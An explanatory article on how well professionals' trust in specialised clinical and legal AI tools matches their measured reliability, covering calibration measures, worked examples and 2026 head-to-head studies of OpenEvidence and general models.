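# Trust in specialised AI tools and how well it matches their reliability

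## What would it mean for trust in a tool to track its reliability?

Specialised AI tools are built or sold for a single domain or task, such as answering doctors' clinical questions, helping lawyers with research or flagging tumours on a scan. Their makers usually present them as more dependable than general models, the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use for almost anything. All language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they produce a false statement or one that their cited source does not support. A doctor or lawyer choosing between a specialised tool and a general one therefore has to judge which is more reliable, meaning which gives correct and safe output more often on the work at hand. People base that judgement partly on experience and partly on names, brands and descriptions. Whether they trust specialised tools more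 is a separate question from whether that trust is justified.

### What makes a tool specialised

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function or domain. Specialised AI products have much less in common with each other than general-purpose ones do.

Some specialised AI tools run on a model trained for a single task. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays and returns a probability of pneumonia cannot draft a letter, as ChatGPT can.

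A developer can also train a general model further on text from one field. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, did this with German medical text, using small models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The extra training greatly improved the models' scores on German medical benchmarks. In head-to-head comparisons with a 24-billion-parameter general model, it multiplied their win rate by about 3.5, though this doesn't necessarily mean they won most of the time. The adapted models also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

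A company can also build a specialised tool around a general model without changing the model itself. The usual additions are standing instructions (a system prompt), an interface designed for the profession, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, software searches a collection such as case law or clinical guidelines and passes what it finds to the model, which answers from those documents. The simplest version is little more than the instructions. Several chat platforms let users store a prompt for a recurring task as a "custom agent", and most such agents rely on capabilities that the host platform already provides, according to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026). *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) sorts the contents of system prompts into categories, and the identities it lists include "Specialized Professional Expert".

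With wrapped products, the difference between specialised and general tools is partly a matter of presentation. The safety report distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system built on it, such as ChatGPT, and one company's bespoke chatbot may run on another company's general system. A lawyer who compares a legal assistant with ChatGPT may be comparing the same model with and without a search engine. The search engine can change how often the answers are right, but the legal assistant's name, which is a specialisation cue, cannot. A specialisation cue is a name, label or description that presents a system as expert in one domain.

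Institutions nevertheless write rules around the distinction between general-purpose and specialised tools. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that New York's court system declares general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal writing and research, "whether operating on a public model or on a private model". It isn't obvious whether a legal research product that runs on a general model counts as general-purpose. The courts' technology division also approves individual products, but its approval means only that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task.

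### Trust, and acting on it

"I trust this tool" can describe an opinion, a willingness or a habit. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) distinguish these in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*. Perceived trustworthiness is a user's judgement of the system, including how competent and honest it is. Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to it based on that judgement. Reliance is what the user then does, such as filing the brief or prescribing the dose.

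Each can occur without the next. A doctor may think highly of a tool and still look up the dose herself, because a mistake could kill someone. A lawyer with a midnight deadline may paste in a paragraph he only half believes. Schlicker and colleagues point out that time pressure and conformity can both produce behaviour that looks like trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still measures trust with one overall self-report. It is not obvious how to compare an average of 5.8 on a seven-point scale with a tool's error rate.

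The standard account of how trust should relate to a machine's abilities predates language models. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on systems such as autopilots and factory controllers. Its examples of failure include both too much and too little reliance on automation. After the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. The current terms are overreliance, which is accepting wrong output, and underreliance, which is rejecting or ignoring right output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to overreliance.

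Lee and See describe the fit between trust and capability along several dimensions. Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. If a user can state trust as the percentage of answers she expects to be right, the mismatch is a subtraction:

*gap = trust − accuracy*

A positive gap is overtrust. Lee and See call a negative one distrust, and it leads people to leave a good tool unused.

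Resolution is how finely trust separates better systems from worse ones. It works like a slope, the change in trust divided by the change in accuracy. If a user's trust rises only from 78% to 82% as the accuracy of her tools rises from 60% to 95%, the slope is 4/35, or about 0.11, where 1 would be ideal. She trusts the worst tools too much and the best too little, but could still look well calibrated on average.

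Specificity is the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between parts of a system and between moments in time. A lawyer with high functional specificity might trust a research tool to find cases but distrust its summaries of them. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as the system's capability changes from moment to moment, which matters when a vendor can replace a product's underlying model overnight. Williams finds a legal counterpart to functional specificity in the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI, under which the proper amount of checking depends on the tool and the task.

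Some researchers use "calibrated trust" differently from Lee and See. Schlicker and colleagues count three definitions: a match between actual and perceived trustworthiness, a match between trust and some property of the system such as its accuracy, and correct behaviour, meaning the user accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. A user can meet one of these standards without meeting another.

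### Two worked examples

Suppose a user trusts a specialised tool at 90% and a general model at 75%, but in tests the specialised tool is right 85% of the time and the general model 90%.

| | Trust | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised tool | 90% | 85% | +5 points |
| General model | 75% | 90% | −15 points |

She overestimates the specialised tool's reliability by only five points, so a study of that tool alone would find her fairly well calibrated. But she ranks the two tools in the wrong order. Over 1,000 questions, the specialised tool she prefers gives 150 wrong answers, while the other would have given 100. Someone who trusted the specialised tool at 65% and the other at 70% would underestimate each by 20 points and still pick the better one. For a person choosing between tools, ranking them correctly matters more than estimating the reliability of each accurately.

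Suppose one tool gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The user accepts 72 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 72 | 14 | 86 |
| Rejected | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

He accepts 86% of the output of a tool that is 80% accurate, which looks close to calibrated. Yet 14 of the 20 errors, or 70%, get past him. The missing measure is discrimination, the extent to which he accepts right answers more often than wrong ones:

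*discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted*

This user accepts 90% of the tool's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, so his discrimination is 20 points, where perfect sorting would score 100. His screening raises accuracy from the tool's 80% to about 84%, since 72 of the 86 answers he keeps are right, but he also rejects eight right answers. Another user could accept 86 answers, of which 79 were right and seven wrong. Her acceptance rate would be the same as his, but she would let through half as many errors. Someone who accepted 80% of the answers at random would, on average, match the tool's accuracy exactly and have no discrimination.

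Williams uses the same two rates for lawyers: how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. He considers the catch rate more critical, and in the example it is 30%.

Some experiments ask people how confident they are in each answer instead of whether they accept it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024) measured calibration by grouping answers by reported confidence. They took the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, then averaged these differences, weighted by group size. They measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

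Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, about the same as the user in the example, who would score 0.60 if ties count as half. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers, which participants never saw, separated right answers from wrong ones better, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right. The models were older and most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so the results are weak evidence of how well a cardiologist would judge an answer on cardiology. They still show that a fluent explanation can leave a reader almost unable to pick out the errors, even when the model's own probabilities are a usable signal of its uncertainty.

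These calculations assume that someone knows which answers are right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied the idea of calibration far beyond the problems it suits. They say it works where the options and outcomes are known and a stable right answer exists. Many real decisions have no such answer, and the advice itself may change what the user wants. This objection is strong for a question such as whether a client should settle, but much weaker for whether a cited case exists, and much of what doctors and lawyers look up can be checked in the same way.

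Even for checkable questions, a single accuracy figure doesn't show how severe a tool's failures are or how likely someone is to catch them. Williams distinguishes both from how often the tool fails. A tool that is wrong 10% of the time about dosage may be worse than one that is wrong 15% of the time about formatting. He adds that errors of omission, such as a missed controlling precedent, don't show in the output. A lawyer can find one only by redoing the research.

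### Separating the label from the accuracy

A user's trust in a tool can match its accuracy by luck. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In their example, well-funded teams tend to produce both polished interfaces and good models, but a user who trusts a tool for its polish will go on trusting it if the model gets worse. They propose measuring trust, changing the system's real ability, and measuring trust again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

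Two kinds of experiment follow from this. If researchers hold the output fixed and change only the label, any difference in trust is an effect of framing. If they hold the label fixed and change how often the output is right, the difference shows tracking. Crossing the two, so that each label appears with each level of accuracy, puts both effects on one scale. With invented figures for average trust, the results might look like this:

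| | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| "Specialist" label | 84% | 78% |
| "General" label | 72% | 66% |

The label adds 12 points of trust in either column, and a 20-point rise in accuracy adds six in either row. The label's effect is twice as large, but that ratio depends on how much the researchers chose to vary accuracy. Dividing the effect of accuracy by the size of the change gives a fairer comparison. Trust rises by 0.3 points for each point of accuracy, so the label has the same effect as a 40-point rise in accuracy would, if the relation held that far. The crossed design can also reveal an interaction between the label and accuracy. If the label added 12 points to the accurate tool and 20 to the inaccurate one, it would be weakening people's response to errors.

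Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested this logic with a claimed accuracy in place of a specialist label. In the main experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their partners again, and could revise each prediction after seeing a model's. Some read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in earlier tests, and others read no figure. The claims were true, because the researchers had built a model with each of those scores, but all the models made the same predictions on the 40 cases in the study. Halfway through, participants saw that the model had been right on 80% of the cases so far.

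The model's stated accuracy affected both how often people switched to its answer and how much they said they trusted it. The effect was smaller after the feedback screen but did not disappear. In further experiments, stated accuracy still had an effect when the model's observed accuracy was 100%, but had at most a very small effect when observed accuracy was 55%. Observed accuracy affected trust regardless of stated accuracy. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) also examined the model's displayed confidence. They found that stated and observed accuracy generally influenced people's willingness to follow the model more than confidence did.

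So framing and tracking can operate together, and in these experiments clear evidence of poor performance nearly eliminated the effect of framing. But the participants were laypeople with at most ten cents at stake on each prediction, and they were given the evidence as a scorecard, which lawyers and doctors seldom have.

A response to a label isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title. Schlicker and colleagues point out that people can't see a system's trustworthiness directly and must infer it from cues, which help to the extent that they correlate with it. If tools sold as specialist average 88% accuracy and general ones 83%, a newcomer who knows nothing else should trust the specialist five points more. In the invented experiment above, seven of the 12 points would then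 be excess trust. A participant who sees identical output under two labels can't know that the researcher has made the label meaningless. Her judgement can be justified by the cues she had and still be inaccurate. Schlicker and colleagues think talk of "calibrated trust" tends to blur this distinction.

Researchers can measure how much a specialist label predicts, and in medicine the answer has depended on the comparison. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) tested 12 models on three tasks involving health records. Relatively small clinical models substantially outperformed general models that worked from instructions and examples in the prompt. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medical models with the general models they were built from, which had the same size and design. With a simple shared set-up, the medical text models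 did better on average in 70.5% of question-answering tasks. When the researchers tuned the prompt separately for each model, the advantage was statistically significant in only 9.4%. Nearly all the medical models had received their extra training mainly on PubMed, a public database of biomedical papers that was often already in the general models' training data.

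## Are specialised clinical tools more accurate than general models?

Doctors seldom choose between a medical model and the general model it came from. They choose between products, and most clinical products pair a language model with a searchable collection of guidelines, journal articles and expert summaries. OpenEvidence, a company valued at $12 billion, gives individual American doctors free access to such a tool and earns money from advertising. UpToDate Expert AI comes from Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns the medical reference work UpToDate. Companies pitch these tools as an antidote to the hallucinations of general models, as Palmer (2026) reported in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*

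In the summer of 2026 three research groups published head-to-head tests. General models came out ahead in one and clinical tools in two.

### Exam questions and 100 real queries

Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin published their comparison in *Nature Medicine* on June 12. They tested five systems on 500 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They also used 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, in which graders check each written answer against a list of criteria. The scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

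| | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

Claude answered 451 of the MedQA questions correctly and OpenEvidence answered 448. On a test of this length, chance can move a score near 90% by about 2.6 points either way, so the two are effectively tied. Gemini's lead of 39 questions over OpenEvidence is too large to attribute to chance. On HealthBench, the weakest general model scored 14 points higher than the better clinical tool.

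The third test used 100 questions that NYU physicians had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT. Three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which system had written it (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). The general models ranked above the clinical tools, both on average and on most individual questions. The clinical tools did about as well as Google's AI Overview, the automatic summary that appears above search results.

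OpenEvidence's main objection was contamination, since MedQA and HealthBench are public and a general model may have seen the questions and answers in training. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the company had chosen to keep such material out of its own training data. Both companies also objected to HealthBench itself, because an AI company built it and language models score the answers. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer at Wolters Kluwer Health, said that those graders "tend to reward family resemblance". In *Benchmark bickering*, the epidemiologist Kucharski describes an example OpenEvidence posted in which its answer scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header.

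The journal's peer reviewers raised a similar worry about circular scoring, and the NYU team added the 100 real queries in response. Those queries were never public, so no model could have memorised them. OpenEvidence complained that the team hadn't explained how it selected them. UpToDate said the sample couldn't be reproduced and lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. The team had released its rubric and some sample questions, but not the full set.

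OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. It said the NYU researchers were building a competing product, had asked for access to OpenEvidence's programming interface (API) to power it, and had published after the company refused. It sent the journal's editors a letter calling for a retraction and a public apology. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests under the journal's and the institution's policies.

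The contamination objection is a good reason to discount the MedQA scores and some reason to discount the HealthBench ones, but it doesn't apply to the 100 real queries. Two outside experts Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, found that part of the study the most compelling, although Ghassemi thought the general models' fluency would have helped them with the physicians who graded the answers.

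### A win for OpenEvidence on its own users' questions

Palmer reports that three days after the NYU paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached a different group of academics about another head-to-head test. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. Their benchmark, Real-POCQi, contains 620 questions that physicians typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. An AI model lightly reworded the questions to remove identifying details.

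The researchers compared OpenEvidence with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. For each question a physician in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers side by side and judged which was better, or whether they were about equal, on five qualities. In all, 149 physicians made 1,156 of these comparisons. The main measure was the win difference:

*win difference = share of comparisons won − share of comparisons lost*

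OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 24.7 points, compared with close to zero for Claude and Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence's win difference was higher for verifiability (26.2), clinical utility (29.6), completeness (30.9) and source quality (38.8).

These numbers measure preference, so a 25-point difference in wins doesn't mean that 25% more of the answers were right. Physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and about equally accurate in the remaining 40% or so. Many of the wins were mild, and OpenEvidence's accuracy lead fell to 9.6 points when Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" ratings. A physician who prefers one answer may think that both are right, or that both are wrong, so the study can't provide the error rate that a doctor would need to decide how much to trust the tool.

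OpenEvidence led on accuracy both when its answer was the shorter of the two (by 17.2 points) and when it was the longer (by 35.9). Its lead grew when the graders could see citations, to 59.3 points for source quality and 59.7 for verifiability. That version of the comparison was secondary because the style of the citations could reveal which company's answer was which.

OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part. None of the authors is affiliated with the company, and Feng analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the survey. About half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. Physicians with accounts gave OpenEvidence an accuracy lead of 33.8 points, while those without gave it a lead of 22.6 points. Familiarity may explain some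 of the result, but physicians without accounts also preferred its answers.

### How often the advice could cause severe harm

Neither of these studies measured how dangerous a bad answer would be. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) designed a benchmark to measure this in *First, do NOHARM*, and a July 2026 version includes scores for four clinical tools. The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers built 100 core cases across ten specialties, then made ten variants of each by changing details that shouldn't alter the advice, such as an irrelevant item of medical history.

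For each case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 across all cases. Three board-certified physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a good answer should include the action, and leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means recommending the action is an error of commission. The further the rating is from the midpoint, the more severe the potential harm. The researchers counted harm as severe only when all three physicians agreed.

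Responses from the four clinical tools, made by OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, carried the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models, according to Palmer. The differences among the clinical tools were not statistically significant. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Recommending no action at all carried the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

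Wu and colleagues also combined precision, the share of recommended actions that were appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that the answer included:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

They gave mild items a weight of 1, moderate items 8 and severe items 24. Suppose a patient needs one action whose omission could cause severe harm, two whose omission could cause moderate harm and four whose omission could cause mild harm. The weights total 44. An answer that omits only the first action has a recall of 20/44, or 45%. An answer that lists only that action and one of the moderate ones has a recall of 32/44, or 73%, though it contains two recommendations instead of six.

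The harm figures are based on the assumption that a doctor would follow the answer as if it were complete. The automatic grader also tended to mark an action as missing when the answer only implied it. The ranking is therefore more informative than the absolute rates, and 2.9% isn't an estimate of how often patients come to harm.

### Why the studies disagree

| | NYU Langone study | Real-POCQi | NOHARM |
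|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench, 100 from NYU's internal GPT | 620 from OpenEvidence; 187 from HealthBench as a check | 100 Stanford consultations and 1,000 variants |
| Specialised tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss, Glass Health |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 language models in the main analysis, including a few medical ones |
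| Access to specialised tools | Web interface, by hand | API | API, with some manual tests |
| Graders | AI panel for the benchmarks; 12 physicians for the real queries | 149 physicians, matched by specialty | AI grader applying specialists' ratings |
| What they scored | Right answers, rubric points, ratings of single answers | Preference between two answers | Harmful omissions and recommendations |
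| Better group | General models | OpenEvidence | Clinical tools |
| Interests at issue | NYU's own clinical model | OpenEvidence ran and paid for the survey | Some authors consult for AI companies, including Google DeepMind |

In the first two studies, the real questions came from users of the kind of tool that did better. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take different questions to different tools, and a company presumably tunes its product to the questions it receives. Oermann told Palmer that NYU physicians tended to ask short questions and that those in Feng's study were far longer. But Feng and colleagues print a random sample of 20 of their questions, and none is longer than a sentence, so length may not be the main difference.

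The source of the questions can't fully explain why the two studies ranked the tools differently, because both also used HealthBench. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general model on HealthBench. Feng's physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than the general models on 187 HealthBench questions, with an accuracy win difference of 14.1 points. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat OpenEvidence in the NYU study and trailed it in Feng's.

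Grading is a likely explanation for the reversal. The NYU team used a panel of AI models to grade HealthBench answers, while Feng and colleagues used physicians. Feng's team also had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs of Real-POCQi answers that the physicians saw. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers on accuracy and clinical utility, which supports the companies' complaint about AI graders. But the AI judges mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. Because they were choosing between two answers instead of applying HealthBench's criteria, the criteria themselves may account for much of the reversal.

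Physicians graded the answers to real queries in both studies, so AI grading can't explain the difference between the studies' results on those queries. The NYU physicians scored each answer separately on a four-point scale and, according to Feng and colleagues, were not known to be matched to the questions by specialty. Feng's graders worked in the relevant specialty and compared answers directly, but they often disagreed with one another. Their agreement beyond chance (weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and only 0.09 for verifiability. A large sample averages out individual preferences, but not one that most physicians share, such as a preference for answers laid out like a clinical reference.

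Clinical tools have built-in instructions that general models lack, so prompting affects how they compare. Wu and colleagues tested each system with the case alone and then with an added request for a complete plan. The request raised the general models' scores and lowered the clinical tools' scores, probably because the clinical tools' built-in instructions already steered them towards the right sort of answer. Feng and colleagues gave the general models little clinical prompting and caution that their results don't show the best these models can do. The limited prompting helps to explain OpenEvidence's win, but better prompts wouldn't necessarily reverse it. In NOHARM, the clinical tools stayed ahead of the four best general models under every prompt.

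The NYU researchers typed every question into the clinical tools by hand because they had no API access. The other two teams used APIs for their main results. Wu and colleagues also tested some products manually, and every product they tested both ways scored lower manually than through the API. They ran the manual tests earlier, in April and May, so product updates may explain part of the gap. If the products do perform worse through their websites than through their APIs, the NYU study understated what the clinical tools can do, and the API results overstate what a doctor gets from the website.

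Which tool does best can also depend on what a study scores. NOHARM penalises omissions heavily, so it rewards a system that lists everything a specialist would want, while a multiple-choice exam gives no credit for completeness. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues (2026) show how much completeness and length can affect a ranking. They gave 20 fictitious breast cancer cases to ChatGPT-5 Thinking, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a German tool certified in the European Union as a medical device. Specialists from seven university breast centres then ranked the unlabelled answers.

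ChatGPT came first in 135 of 140 rankings. Its average ratings were between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5 in every category, including safety and adherence to guidelines, while neither specialised tool averaged above 2.9 in any category. But its answers were longer, averaging 927 words against 419 for Prof. Valmed and 322 for OpenEvidence, and each took 159 seconds to write, compared with nine for OpenEvidence. The researchers removed the citations, which are a large part of what the clinical tools offer. They also used a detailed prompt written for breast cancer and ran the test in August and September 2025. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the ratings covered quality and safety as well as completeness. For a full treatment plan, a slower general model with a good prompt may have been the better choice at the time.

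Products also changed between the tests. The general models in Feng's study were the same age as those in the NYU study or newer, so time should have helped them. Yet OpenEvidence trailed them in the NYU study and led them in Feng's, which is easier to explain if OpenEvidence had improved. The NYU team may also have updated the general models but kept its older answers from OpenEvidence. Freudenberg and colleagues cite an early version of the NYU study, from December 2025, in which OpenEvidence scored 89.6% for medical knowledge. The published paper reports exactly the same score, though the GPT model had changed from ChatGPT-5 to GPT-5.2.

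Each of these comparisons involved a possible conflict of interest. OpenEvidence started the comparison that it won, and it could choose a moment when it expected to do well. The NYU group was developing its own clinical model. Several NOHARM authors consult for Google DeepMind, but that interest would favour the general models, which lost. However, vendors could decide whether to take part in NOHARM, so the four clinical tools are the ones whose makers agreed to be tested. The researchers shared manual results with the companies and released sample cases before the holdouts granted API access, and UpToDate doesn't appear in the API results.

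NOHARM is the strongest of the three comparisons despite this. Its cases did not come from users of either kind of tool, specialists rated each action in advance, and 70% of the cases were private. Models that the researchers deliberately trained on the public cases did nearly perfectly on those cases and much worse on the private ones. None of the tested systems showed this pattern. NOHARM supports the fairly narrow conclusion that in mid-2026 several clinical tools were less likely than general models to leave something important out of advice on a specialist's question. It is poor evidence about tools it didn't include.

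### How retrieval can help or harm an answer

The makers of clinical tools credit much of the tools' reliability to RAG, in which the model answers from documents fetched for the question. These documents can include guidelines published after the model's training ended, and they give the doctor a source to check. But Oermann points out that the search may fetch the wrong references. When answering, the model may also rely on a passage that doesn't fit the patient, or miss the one sentence that does.

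The net effect depends on how good the search is and how much the model knew already. Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly on its own. With the right passage it answers 95% correctly, and with a misleading one 70%. If the search finds the right passage with probability *p*, then:

*accuracy with retrieval = 95p + 70(1 − p)*

A retrieval system that clearly improved an older model might add little to a new one, or even make it worse. In an invented example, a model answers 85% of questions correctly unaided, 95% when its search succeeds and 70% when the search fails. Retrieval then improves overall accuracy only if more than 60% of searches succeed. If a better model gets 92% right unaided and the other two figures stay the same, that threshold rises to 88%.

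Measured gains from web search are small on average and larger where a model's knowledge is likely to be out of date. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, turned 436 articles from the reference work BMJ Best Practice into thousands of patient scenarios and tested Google's Gemini models on them. Web search raised adherence to the recommendations by 0.8 percentage points on average and by 4.6 points on guidance that had recently changed. It also narrowed the models' deficit on international guidance by 4.2 points. Having the model combine several draft answers raised adherence by 2.2 points on average, more than search did.

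When the researchers put the relevant guidance directly into the model's input, the model consistently did better with condensed excerpts than with full articles. Earlier research that they cite gives two reasons: models often underuse details buried in long inputs, and irrelevant text on a related topic makes their answers worse. Finding the right guidance was harder when the patient's symptoms could point to many conditions, which is when a doctor may most want help. Most of the researchers work for Google, and they tested only Google's models, with a Gemini model as the grader. That is a reason to be cautious about the absolute scores, but less so about the comparison between Gemini with and without search.

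A model can also have the right evidence and fail to use it, either because it sticks with what it learned in training or because it relies too heavily on a flawed source. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tests this by giving models a superseded recommendation along with supporting evidence from the updated guideline, and asking for current advice. The failures it reports are mainly in this condition. A search engine can't fix them because the model already has the new evidence, and a correct citation beneath the answer might hide the error.

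A tool's accuracy also depends on the collection of sources it searches. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries ran standard searches in OpenEvidence on ten common conditions and rated the results themselves. They judged about 88% of the results completely or almost entirely accurate. Searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than those from elsewhere. The same tool can therefore be more reliable for a doctor in Boston than for one in Nairobi.

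General models can now search the web too. Feng and colleagues turned on web search for all three general models they tested, so OpenEvidence's advantage in that study can't come from retrieval alone. It may come from a better collection of sources, a better method of selecting passages, or instructions that suit doctors. OpenEvidence's largest lead was in source quality, which fits the first two explanations. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the clinical vendors don't publish their architectures or base models.

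### When everyone passes the exam

In September 2026 OpenEvidence announced that a new model, Darwin, had answered every MedQA question correctly (Bruce, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, September 8, 2026). TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives the company's own figures for Darwin and three general models. The error counts below are calculated from the percentages and the test's 660 questions.

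| | Score | Wrong answers out of 660 |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.7% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 6 |

The top and bottom scores differ by six questions. A model with no errors in 660 questions could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.45% (at 95% confidence), and Claude's observed rate was 0.3%, so the test can't show that Darwin knows more medicine than Claude. When models make so few errors, a handful of disputed answers could decide the ranking, and a model that had memorised the official answers would outscore one that reasoned its way to a defensible alternative.

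The exam no longer distinguishes between products because almost all of them pass it. In the NYU study, the best and worst systems were nine points apart, and by September all four of these models were within one point of each other. A doctor who took "100%" to mean that OpenEvidence was far more reliable than ChatGPT would be relying on a difference of under 1% on questions unlike the ones she asks.

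Most doctors also don't use Darwin, which OpenEvidence offers as a research preview to institutional partners and researchers. The default model on its platform is Osler, which answers in under five seconds. Darwin's perfect score is therefore weak evidence for the accuracy of the answers most doctors get.

OpenEvidence had called MedQA contaminated when the NYU results came out in June. Kucharski noted that the company had also announced a perfect licensing-exam score the summer before, and he asked whether it would have dismissed the exam if its tool had done badly. This time the company added its own caveat that benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas clinical tools are meant to help a physician decide. It also reported that Darwin beat the three general models on NOHARM and two other benchmarks. Those benchmarks leave more room for higher scores than MedQA does, but the company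 ran the tests itself.

### Comparisons since September

Few independent tests since then have compared the widely used clinical products with current general models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a less familiar clinical system, Doctorina, with eight physicians and four general models. The systems had to gather information from 150 synthetic patients in Polish before giving a diagnosis and a plan. Doctorina's first diagnosis matched the reference answer in 82.0% of cases, against 57.0% for the physicians. It had the highest diagnostic scores of any group, followed by the open-weight model Kimi K3.

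The specialised system had no such lead on management, meaning tests and treatment. Claude Opus 5 came first, with Doctorina and Kimi K3 close behind. Doctors seem to need help with treatment more often than with diagnosis. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on the French-language site iamedicale.org, summarises a study in the medical journal *JAMA* of 271 million questions that American clinicians had put to OpenEvidence by June 2026. Treatment accounted for 33.1% of the questions and diagnosis for 13.9%.

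## Are specialised legal research tools more accurate than general models?

Lawyers have less independent evidence to go on than doctors. The most detailed test of legal research products, from spring 2024, covered LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The two companies have long dominated legal research in the United States, but neither took part in the main later comparison with a general model. The products tested in 2024 have since been replaced or rebuilt, so their scores don't show how accurate the current ones are. The scores are still useful for checking the companies' advertising, which had promised research free of hallucinations.

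### The 2024 test

For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues assembled 202 legal questions. They preregistered the questions on March 22, 2024, putting them on record before running the test so that they couldn't pick the ones that the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. For example, one asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

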